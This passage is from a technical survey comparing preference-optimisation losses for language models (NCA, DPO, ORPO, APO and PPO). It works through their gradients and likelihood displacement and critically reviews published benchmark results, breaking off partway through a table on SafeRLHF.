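For a pair, with $\alpha$ going to 0 as before, the NCA loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_w} = \tfrac32\,\sigma(r_w)-1, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r_l} = \tfrac12\,\sigma(r_l)$$

The derivative for the chosen response is zero when $\sigma(r_w) = 2/3$, which means $r_w = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The second derivative, $\tfrac32\sigma(r_w)(1-\sigma(r_w))$, is always positive, so this is a minimum. The loss pushes $r_w$ up when it is below $\ln 2$ and down when it is above. The derivative for the rejected response is always positive, so the loss always pushes $r_l$ down, but the derivative approaches zero as $r_l$ falls.

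The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, so the chosen response reaches its target when its log-likelihood has risen by $\ln 2/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 6.9 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes the response $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is 69 nats, a factor of about $10^{30}$. Chen and colleagues used 0.01 for UltraFeedback and 0.1 for a dataset of reasoning problems.

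These rises are for the whole response, whatever its length. A rise of 6.9 nats is 0.69 per token over 10 tokens, but only 0.014 per token over 500. Some targets also can't be reached. A 100-token response with an average log probability of −0.5 per token has a total of −50, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the target is −43.1. At $\beta = 0.01$ the target would be +19, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed one, so the loss never stops pushing the response's probability up.

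The value of $\beta$ also determines how far the rejected response's log-probability falls before the push on it fades. The push drops to a tenth of its initial size at $r_l \approx -2.9$, which corresponds to a fall of 29 nats if $\beta = 0.1$ and 294 nats if $\beta = 0.01$.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss allows the likelihood of chosen responses to fall, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fall after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

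Razin and colleagues showed that one prompt with one-word answers is enough to cause it. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO to prefer "Yes" to "No" on that prompt. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes", so the displacement was benign. Probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement.

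In their explanation, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by that token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may match some third token better than the chosen one. The third token's score then rises most, and the chosen token can lose probability because the probabilities must sum to 1.

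For longer responses, Razin and colleagues computed a similarity score from the hidden vectors along both texts. They then trained models with DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of similarity. The likelihood of the chosen responses rose when the two responses in each pair were least similar, but it fell further as similarity increased. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also suggests shared representations as a possible cause of the drop, because a gradient step on one pair shifted the likelihood of responses with similar meanings.

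DPO does nothing to counter displacement, whereas NCA responds to the level of each implicit reward. The table gives the force on each response, meaning the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that response's implicit reward:

| $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO: up on chosen, down on rejected | NCA: up on chosen | NCA: down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
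| −1 | −3 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The last two rows have the same gap of 2, so DPO applies the same forces in both. In the last row, the chosen response has become less likely, and NCA applies a strong upward force to it and very little force to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of chosen responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO, and they suggest this explains NCA's better results on reasoning tasks.

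### How far the protection goes

Training starts with both implicit rewards at zero (the top row of the table), where NCA's gradient is exactly half of DPO's and points in the same direction. So if similar hidden vectors make DPO's first small step lower the probability of the chosen response, NCA's first step lowers it too, and NCA can only correct the fall after it has begun.

The NCA loss can also fall when the chosen response becomes less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives the same loss, 0.626, when the chosen response doubles in likelihood and the rejected one halves as it does when they drop to a half and an eighth of their original likelihoods. The NCA loss starts at 1.386 and falls to 1.353 in the first case and 1.355 in the second, so NCA barely distinguishes between the two cases when the movements are this small.

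For larger movements, NCA sets a floor on the chosen response's reward $r_w$, which DPO does not. Even if the rejected response's term shrinks to zero, the loss returns to its starting value of 1.386 once $r_w$ falls to about −0.85, so any pair whose loss has improved must have a chosen reward above that level. Because the loss is convex in $r_w$, the same floor applies to the average chosen reward over a dataset whose average loss has improved. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the floor still allows the chosen response's log-probability to drop by 8.5 nats, which makes the response about 5,000 times less likely, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it allows a drop of 85 nats.

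Chen and colleagues prove that NCA's optimum is $\pi^*$, the same target policy as in InfoNCA and RLHF. The proof assumes unlimited data, responses sampled from the reference model, and unlimited model capacity. With unlimited capacity, training could set the likelihood of each response independently, as long as the total stayed at one. This assumption excludes the shared weights that cause displacement.

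The proof also assumes $\beta = 1$. With a smaller $\beta$, the separate targets generally can't all be met. Suppose the optimal policy makes half of the reference model's outputs 1.5 times as likely and the other half 0.5 times as likely, which keeps the total probability at one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the NCA targets raise these ratios to the tenth power, giving 57.7 and 0.001. The total probability would then have to be about 29, so training has to compromise between the targets. InfoNCA avoids this conflict because its loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the ratios.

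Sampling matters more for NCA than for InfoNCA because the estimate of $Z(x)$ cancels in InfoNCA but sets the level of every target in NCA. The estimate is wrong for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different models, not from the reference model. It is also crude, since it uses only the few responses available for each prompt. With one pair, the chosen response gets a target of $\ln 2$ whether it is excellent or merely less bad than the other.

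Earlier work on noise-contrastive estimation found a related trade-off. Ma and Collins proved in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) that, to find the right answer given enough data, the ranking form on which InfoNCA is modelled needs weaker assumptions than the binary form behind NCA. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) explains that the binary form fails if it uses one number for a normalising constant that varies with the input. NCA avoids this particular problem because its implicit reward can take a different level for each prompt, but it still has to estimate that level.

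An independent test comes from speech synthesis. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained models that write speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen responses were human recordings and the rejected ones were the model's own outputs. After training a model called CosyVoice, they measured the average change in log-likelihood per token on fixed sets of both:

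| Method | $\beta$ | Recordings | Model's own outputs | Share of recordings that became likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | −1.448 | 0% |
| DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | −22.301 | 0% |
| NCA | 0.1 | +0.033 | −0.420 | 96.0% |
| NCA | 0.01 | +0.061 | −7.078 | 97.6% |

NCA worked as claimed here, and the much larger fall in the likelihood of the model's own outputs at $\beta = 0.01$ is consistent with the downward force fading more slowly. The result was weaker on a second model, GPT-SoVITS. Across four training set-ups, two of which used synthetic speech instead of recordings, NCA raised the likelihood of only 58% to 75% of the expert examples. In one set-up, which began with targets that were part recording and part model output, DPO raised the likelihood of 85% of the expert examples, compared with 58% for NCA.

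Vu and colleagues conclude that a loss can favor particular likelihood changes without guaranteeing them in a model with shared weights. They also find that a higher likelihood for the expert speech doesn't reliably make the generated speech more intelligible.

### Other losses that anchor likelihood

DPO-Positive, from the 2024 paper *Smaug*, adds a term to the DPO loss. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the term keeps log-likelihoods high when the two responses differ by only a few edits, where DPO can lose accuracy. Razin and colleagues tested edit distance as a predictor of displacement and found that it didn't identify the pairs responsible. Their result casts doubt on small edit distance as the cause, though the added term may still help.

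D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed a family of losses that specify which way each likelihood should move. APO-zero raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

At the start of training, APO-zero and NCA have identical gradients. They differ once the chosen response's reward, $r_w$, moves away from zero. APO-zero's upward push on $r_w$, $\sigma(r_w)(1-\sigma(r_w))$, is greatest at zero and fades in both directions. At $r_w = -3$, this push is 0.05, compared with 0.93 for NCA. When $r_w$ rises past $\ln 2$, APO-zero still pushes it gently up, while NCA pushes it down.

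The CosyVoice results fit this difference. At $\beta = 0.1$, APO-zero raised the recordings' log-likelihood by 0.083 per token, compared with 0.033 for NCA. At $\beta = 0.01$, where NCA's target is ten times further away, the gains were similar, at 0.056 for APO-zero and 0.061 for NCA.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also question whether chosen responses should become likelier at all. A preference label only means that one response is better than another. If the model already writes better answers than both, imitating the chosen one makes it worse. For this case they designed APO-down, which lowers both responses and the rejected one further:

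$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}} = \sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

"Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions" compared APO-zero and APO-down by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss and testing it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. On UltraFeedback pairs, where weaker models had written about 80% of the chosen responses, APO-down raised the score by an average of 0.6 points over the training run, while APO-zero lowered it by 2.0. On a dataset whose chosen responses were GPT-4-turbo's revisions of the model's own answers, APO-zero raised the score by 2.9 points and APO-down lowered it by 5.2.

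D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' argument also applies to NCA, though they didn't test it. Its pairwise loss has a positive target for every chosen response, so it suits data whose chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. With a strong model and older data, it may be better to let the chosen responses become less likely.

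## The authors' experiments with all weights trained

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO mainly on general chat. Chen and colleagues tested NCA on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, where the chosen response is often a correct solution, and they state that they trained all of the model's parameters in this experiment. Hong and colleagues never say so outright, but their training details mention no adapters, and they spread each 7-billion-parameter model over four A100 GPUs, which makes sense for full fine-tuning and would be excessive for LoRA. (They did use paged AdamW, an optimiser from the QLoRA paper, but it works without adapters.)

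### ORPO on small models

The most controlled comparison used OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each size, Hong and colleagues trained an SFT model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the chosen responses, then ran DPO and PPO from that SFT model. They ran ORPO from the pre-trained model. They then compared the trained models' answers to the test prompts in pairs, using a reward model to pick the better answer. The reward model was a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT trained on the same dataset's preference pairs.

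The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won:

| Dataset | Model size | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

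These figures had standard deviations of about one point or less over three rounds of sampling. The deviations reflect variation in the sampled answers, and a second training run could differ by more.

ORPO did worse than DPO at the smallest size, about as well at the middle one and better at the largest. Hong and colleagues see a trend with scale, which may be real but rests on three sizes. They also used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate for DPO at every size, and those settings may have suited the 1.3-billion-parameter model less well.

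The judge is also a limitation. It was trained on the same preference pairs as ORPO and DPO, so a win means that an answer fits that dataset's preferences better, as estimated by a small and imperfect model. Neither people nor a stronger language model judged the OPT answers.

### PPO and its reward model

PPO optimised its answers against a 350-million-parameter reward model, and the 1.3-billion-parameter one then scored them. Using separate models for training and scoring is sensible, since a PPO model can learn to exploit its own reward model's mistakes, which would inflate its scores if the same reward model did both. But this design gave PPO the weaker of the two available reward models. DPO and ORPO learned directly from the preference labels, so errors in the small reward model couldn't affect them.

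The win rates suggest that PPO trained badly. On UltraFeedback, ORPO beat the 350-million-parameter PPO model 85.8% of the time but the SFT model that PPO started from only 80.5% of the time, so PPO probably made that model worse by the judge's standard. At the other two sizes, ORPO's win rates against PPO and SFT were within four points of each other, so PPO probably improved on SFT only slightly, if at all. PPO helped more on HH-RLHF, at least at the smallest and largest sizes. Hong and colleagues also noticed the low rewards on UltraFeedback and attributed them to PPO's instability and the mismatch between the two reward models.

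They also note that PPO tends to need an extensive search for good settings, yet they report only one set for UltraFeedback. That set forced every response during PPO training to be at least 128 tokens long, even when a short answer would have been better.

The experiment therefore shows that ORPO beat a PPO pipeline with a small reward model and no reported tuning. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from the PPO algorithm and how much from the quality of its reward signal. A better test would have trained PPO with a reward model as large as the judge, and used a separate model as the judge. Other groups have since tuned PPO more carefully and got much better results.

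### Epochs and tuning

ORPO could also train for longer than the methods it competed with:

| Method | Starts from | Peak learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Pre-trained model | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| DPO | SFT model | $5\times10^{-6}$ | Up to 3 |
| ORPO | Pre-trained model | $8\times10^{-6}$ | Up to 10 |

For DPO, Hong and colleagues kept the checkpoint from the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out data, usually the first or second. For ORPO, they chose from ten epochs in the same way but don't report which one they kept. The exception was Mistral, which they trained with ORPO for a single epoch.

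This matters most for the comparison with SFT. ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss, so a run of several epochs trains the model to imitate each chosen response several times, while the SFT baseline was trained on each only once. ORPO's 69% to 84% win rates over SFT therefore combine the effect of the odds-ratio penalty with any effect of the extra imitation. The paper doesn't include an SFT run with the same number of epochs, which would have separated the two effects.

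The longer schedule also affects the case for ORPO's efficiency. Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs half as many forward passes as DPO because it has no reference model. The saving in total computation is smaller, about a quarter. If a forward pass is one unit and a backward pass roughly two, each preference pair takes about eight units with DPO (two forward passes through each model and two backward passes through the trained one) and six with ORPO. Ten epochs of ORPO then take 60 units per pair, compared with 27 for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. ORPO still needs less memory, but on this schedule it uses about twice the computation. With one epoch, as for Mistral, it uses much less.

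### ORPO on larger models

Hong and colleagues then trained Phi-2, Llama-2 and Mistral on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | AlpacaEval 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 0.11 (0.06) | 48.37 (1.77) |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.78 (0.22) | 50.63 (1.77) |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 6.35 (0.74) | 71.80 (1.59) |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 4.96 (0.67) | 71.34 (1.59) |
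| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 9.44 (0.85) | 81.26 (1.37) |
| Zephyr-beta | 10.99 (0.96) | 90.60 (1.03) |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha | 11.33 (0.97) | 87.92 (1.14) |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta | 12.20 (0.98) | 91.41 (1.15) |

The Phi-2 result looks the most impressive, but its baselines are very weak. ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 is eight times DPO's, a gap far too large to be sampling error. However, DPO's gain over SFT on AlpacaEval 1 is only 2.3 points, within the error, and the SFT model almost never beat GPT-4. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, ORPO is mostly SFT on the same chosen responses. It's hard to believe that the penalty alone raised the score from 0.11% to 6.35%, and the difference in training length probably explains part of the gain.

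The problem was more obvious with Llama-2, whose output could not be evaluated after one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, or after SFT alone. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that ORPO learns faster from limited data. A fault in the SFT setup seems at least as likely, because SFT on tens of thousands of examples normally produces a usable 7-billion-parameter chat model. For example, the SFT model behind Zephyr scores 85.2% on AlpacaEval 1 in Chen and colleagues' results, although its base model and training data are different. Llama-2's output was already unusable before DPO began, so the failure is not evidence against DPO.

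The only comparison for Llama-2 trained with ORPO is Llama-2 Chat, Meta's own RLHF model. The ORPO model scored higher than Llama-2 Chat, even the 13-billion-parameter version. But Meta used different training data, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, a model closely related to the judge, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to ORPO.

#### The comparison with Zephyr

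Zephyr-beta is the best baseline in the paper. Its developers also started from Mistral 7B, ran SFT on UltraChat, a separate set of conversations, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-alpha had one epoch of ORPO on UltraFeedback and no separate SFT.

On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-ORPO-alpha leads Zephyr-beta by 0.34 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so this is a tie. On AlpacaEval 1, Zephyr-beta leads by 2.7 points. The model card for *Mistral-ORPO-⍺ (7B)* gives MT-Bench scores of 7.23 for Mistral-ORPO-alpha and 7.34 for Zephyr-beta, which are too close to matter much. Mistral-ORPO-beta does slightly better than the alpha version because it was trained on a cleaned version of the dataset, with the same training configuration.

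ORPO does better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Under strict scoring, Mistral-ORPO-alpha followed every instruction on 50.1% of prompts and Zephyr-beta on 42.3%, according to the code repository published by KAIST AI, the ORPO team's institute. This result is useful because GPT-4 plays no part in the scoring. However, the repository takes Zephyr's figure from a Twitter post, so the two evaluations may have differed in details such as the prompt format.

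The repository also lists a win rate of 12.2% for Mistral-ORPO-beta on AlpacaEval 2, or 14.7% after a correction for answer length. Since the correction raised the score, the model's wins probably weren't due to long answers.

I think the Zephyr comparison is good evidence that ORPO is convenient, since one run on one dataset produced a chat model about as good as Zephyr, which took two stages and more data. It is weaker evidence about whether the ORPO loss is better than the DPO loss, because the two models also differ in their SFT data and in who tuned them.

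Hong and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were. They sampled five responses to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts, converted them to vectors with Google's Gemini-Pro and measured the similarity between vectors, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. For Phi-2, answers to the same prompt were more alike under ORPO (0.89) than under DPO (0.80), while answers to different prompts were less alike under ORPO (0.52) than under DPO (0.60). They infer that ORPO's answers are more specific to the instruction. A poorly trained baseline would produce the same pattern, because a weak model's answers to unrelated questions tend to resemble one another. The comparison also includes a Llama-2 model trained with SFT and DPO, a combination whose output they could not evaluate on AlpacaEval.

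### NCA on reasoning problems

To test NCA, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B for one epoch with DPO and with NCA. They used preference pairs from UltraFeedback and from UltraInteract, a dataset for complex reasoning.

The eight tests cover general reasoning (BBH), programming (LeetCode and HumanEval) and mathematics. GSM-Plus contains altered versions of GSM8K problems, MATH has competition problems, and TheoremQA has questions that require a theorem. SVAMP and ASDiv are simpler word problems of the kind set in primary school. The last row leaves these two out and is calculated from the other six:

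| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: NCA | 8x7B: SFT | 8x7B: DPO | 8x7B: NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
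| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average of all eight | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Average without SVAMP and ASDiv | 22.3 | 20.7 | 24.3 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 48.3 |

NCA raised the 7B model's average by 11 points, but 86% of that gain came from two tests, SVAMP and ASDiv. On the other six, NCA averaged about 2 points higher than SFT and less than 4 points higher than DPO.

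The 7B model's starting scores on SVAMP and ASDiv are strange because it solved about as many of these simple problems as of the harder ones in GSM-Plus. It may have lost points for something other than arithmetic, such as answer format, in which case NCA could have raised the scores a lot just by teaching the expected format. DPO's scores are also odd, since they rose on both simple tests but fell by more than half on GSM-Plus.

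Another difference between the two models is that Mixtral went through SFT on UltraInteract's chosen responses before preference training, while the 7B model started from an existing chat model that had not. The 7B model was therefore first trained on these worked solutions during preference training. NCA raises the likelihood of chosen responses, so it could partly make up for the missing SFT stage, but DPO can lower that likelihood, which put it at a disadvantage. Running SFT on UltraInteract before each method would have been a fairer test at this size.

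Mixtral had that preparation, and its results are more informative. NCA's gain over SFT shrinks to 1.6 points on all eight tests, but its lead over DPO is still 7.8 points, mostly because DPO made the model worse. The drop extends beyond the two simple tests. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the model solved 100 before either method was applied, 78 after DPO and 103 after NCA.

How general that damage is depends on the settings. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for both methods. The same $\beta$ doesn't make the two losses equally strong, since only NCA uses it to set a target for each response. When they tried eight values of $\beta$ on UltraFeedback, DPO could collapse at some settings, while NCA was more tolerant. If DPO is that sensitive, results from one value of $\beta$ are weak evidence that it harms reasoning. NCA's tolerance would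 still be a practical advantage for anyone who can't search for a good value.

Chen and colleagues note that the paper that introduced UltraInteract also found DPO unsuitable for reasoning. This is weak confirmation, because the two papers share authors and a training recipe. Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs or standard errors for these tests, so the 1.6-point gain over SFT is uncertain, though the 22-problem drop on HumanEval is less likely to be noise.

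The experiment changes the whole loss at once, so it can't confirm the authors' explanation that NCA did better by keeping the correct solutions likely. Adding an SFT term to DPO would have tested this more directly, because it would help keep the chosen responses likely without adding NCA's separate targets.

ORPO was an obvious candidate for the same test because it has its own SFT term, but Chen and colleagues didn't train it on UltraInteract. They only list Mistral-ORPO-beta's published chat scores for reference, beside models they trained with QLoRA from a different starting point. Neither team's experiments therefore show whether ORPO or NCA performs better when all the weights are trained.

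## Comparisons with PPO and DPO by other groups

The PPO model that lost to ORPO in Hong and colleagues' experiments had a small reward model and little reported tuning, so the result doesn't establish whether dropping reinforcement learning hurts performance. Other groups have trained PPO more carefully, but they mostly compared it with DPO, so their results are only indirect evidence about ORPO and NCA.

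Replacing PPO with DPO changes the loss, the source of the feedback, and the responses that the model learns from. If PPO performs better, any of these differences could be the reason. This matters because someone using ORPO or NCA can improve the data or sample new responses without going back to PPO.

### Tuned PPO against DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from a standard PPO implementation with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. The first was to normalise advantages, the amounts by which responses did better than the value model predicted, within each batch. The second was to use a much larger batch. The third was to update the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's weights, so that the KL penalty didn't hold the policy close to the original SFT model.

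They tested each version on HH-RLHF with Llama-2 7B, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, with Code Llama 34B. A reward model that played no part in training scored the dialogue. The programming figures are the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 5 attempts (APPS, introductory level) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContest):

| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS | CodeContest |
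|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

Tuning hardly mattered for dialogue, where the basic version was already close to the best score. On programming, basic PPO did serious damage to the SFT model and the tuned version improved it. Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with most of the benefit, but in these figures advantage normalisation contributed more, with 20 points on APPS against 4 for the batch size. (They added the changes in a fixed order, so the shares might differ in another order.)

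Tuned PPO had a real but modest advantage over DPO on HH-RLHF. It scored 0.718 to DPO's 0.611, and in direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, its answers won 42% of the time and lost 30%, with the rest ties.

The programming results were more lopsided. APPS has no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO, which samples new responses from the model, labels them, trains on the resulting pairs, and can then repeat the process. The table gives the percentage of APPS problems solved within five attempts:

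| Code Llama | Level | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13B | Competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size, but it didn't beat plain SFT at 7 billion parameters, so even tuned PPO was only worth running on the larger models.

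On CodeContest, the team generated 1,000 programs per problem, checked them against the public tests, and submitted ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2%, and ordinary DPO none. After one epoch, the DPO model was writing meaningless snippets of code.

A score of zero means that DPO training collapsed, since weaker training would have left the model near its starting point. It is weak evidence of how well DPO could do here. The main text reports detailed ablations for PPO but no comparable search over DPO's $\beta$ or learning rate, and Chen and colleagues had also found that DPO collapses at some values of $\beta$. The experiment shows that DPO can fail badly on code, and that PPO did not when its setup was studied in this much detail.

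PPO also had an unusually reliable reward in these programming experiments. A program earned 10 points if it passed all of a problem's tests and nothing otherwise, so there were no errors from a learned reward model. Helpfulness can't be checked with a test suite, so the programming result may not carry over to chat.

The main text doesn't specify whether Xu and colleagues trained all of the weights or adapters.

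### The data and the reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, designed their experiments to separate the algorithm from the data and the reward model. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had been through SFT, and trained it on five preference datasets. DPO used the pairs directly. PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs, with prompts from the same dataset, so the two methods had the same labels. (The main text doesn't say whether they used adapters here either.)

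The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

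PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant in a paired test. The choice of data had a much larger effect. Switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised scores by 6.3 points with either algorithm. Chatbot Arena was also the smallest dataset, but size doesn't explain the ranking of the other four, because Ivison and colleagues had cut them to the same number of pairs.

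The differences on individual skills were larger than the average difference. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but this gain came entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where PPO's safety score was 79.4 and DPO's was 67.3. On the other four datasets PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average, so the gain doesn't show that PPO is safer in general. Chatbot Arena's volunteers seem to have preferred some toxic answers, and DPO learned more of that preference than PPO did.

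Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics and reasoning problems step by step, even when the prompt gave no examples of this. This behavior may explain some of the gain in reasoning, and it would be hard to learn from a fixed dataset whose chosen answers don't show it.

#### Better reward models

Next they replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback labels. The larger model was clearly better at picking the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, raising the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one.

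Little of this carried over to PPO. The PPO model's overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, although its GSM8K score rose from 53% to 58%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on more varied data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, compared with 61.0 for the original. But the PPO model trained with it was slightly worse, averaging 61.6.

Hong and colleagues' small reward model probably weakened their PPO baseline, but Ivison and colleagues' experiments suggest that a larger one might have improved general chat only modestly. Poor PPO settings may have been the bigger problem.

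PPO can also learn from prompts without labelled responses, since the reward model can score whatever the policy generates. DPO, ORPO and NCA can't use such prompts until someone generates and judges responses. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the GSM8K score from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. However, adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture didn't improve the overall average, and on a Llama 3 model it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

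The Llama 3 experiment otherwise agreed with the rest. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. In one sentence, the paper reports that DPO did better than PPO here, but its table shows the opposite.

Together with Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests that how much performance drops without PPO depends on the task. On chat, with the same labels, the drop is about a point on broad averages, and a better dataset can easily make a larger difference. The drop seems larger on code and mathematics, where PPO can explore many solutions and a reward can separate right answers from wrong ones.

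### Fresh responses and fixed datasets

PPO trains on newly sampled responses, which researchers call on-policy or online training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classes PPO and GRPO as online methods and ORPO as an offline one. People usually train ORPO on previously collected responses, but its loss does not require this. Iterative DPO, another direct method, trains on newly sampled responses.

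Xu and colleagues argue that fixed data causes a specific problem for DPO. Suppose there are three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the dataset contains a single pair in which the first response beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for the first and second response, the DPO loss is

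$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is zero whenever $b = 0$, for any $a$. A model that gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the unseen third response 0.9 therefore has a DPO loss of zero. PPO can't produce such a model, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never produces.

They prove more generally that, with exact optimisation, every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise it are out of PPO's reach. Real language models give every response some probability, so PPO's penalty is finite in practice and protects less than in the example. Still, in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

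The objection applies less to ORPO and NCA. In the three-response example, ORPO's SFT term is $-\log a$, which is zero when $a = 1$ and 2.3 when $a = 0.1$, so moving probability from the first response to the third raises the loss. With $\beta = 1$, NCA's target for the chosen response's implicit reward is $\ln 2$, which correctly doubles that response's probability from 0.5 to 1. Neither loss includes the third response, but both are lowest when the first response has probability 1, which leaves none for the third.

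#### Separating fresh samples from better pairs

An experiment on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, gives the best view of what fresh responses contribute. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained Llama-2 7B, first with SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and in some runs with further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Helpfulness is relative to a published model called Beaver:

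| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
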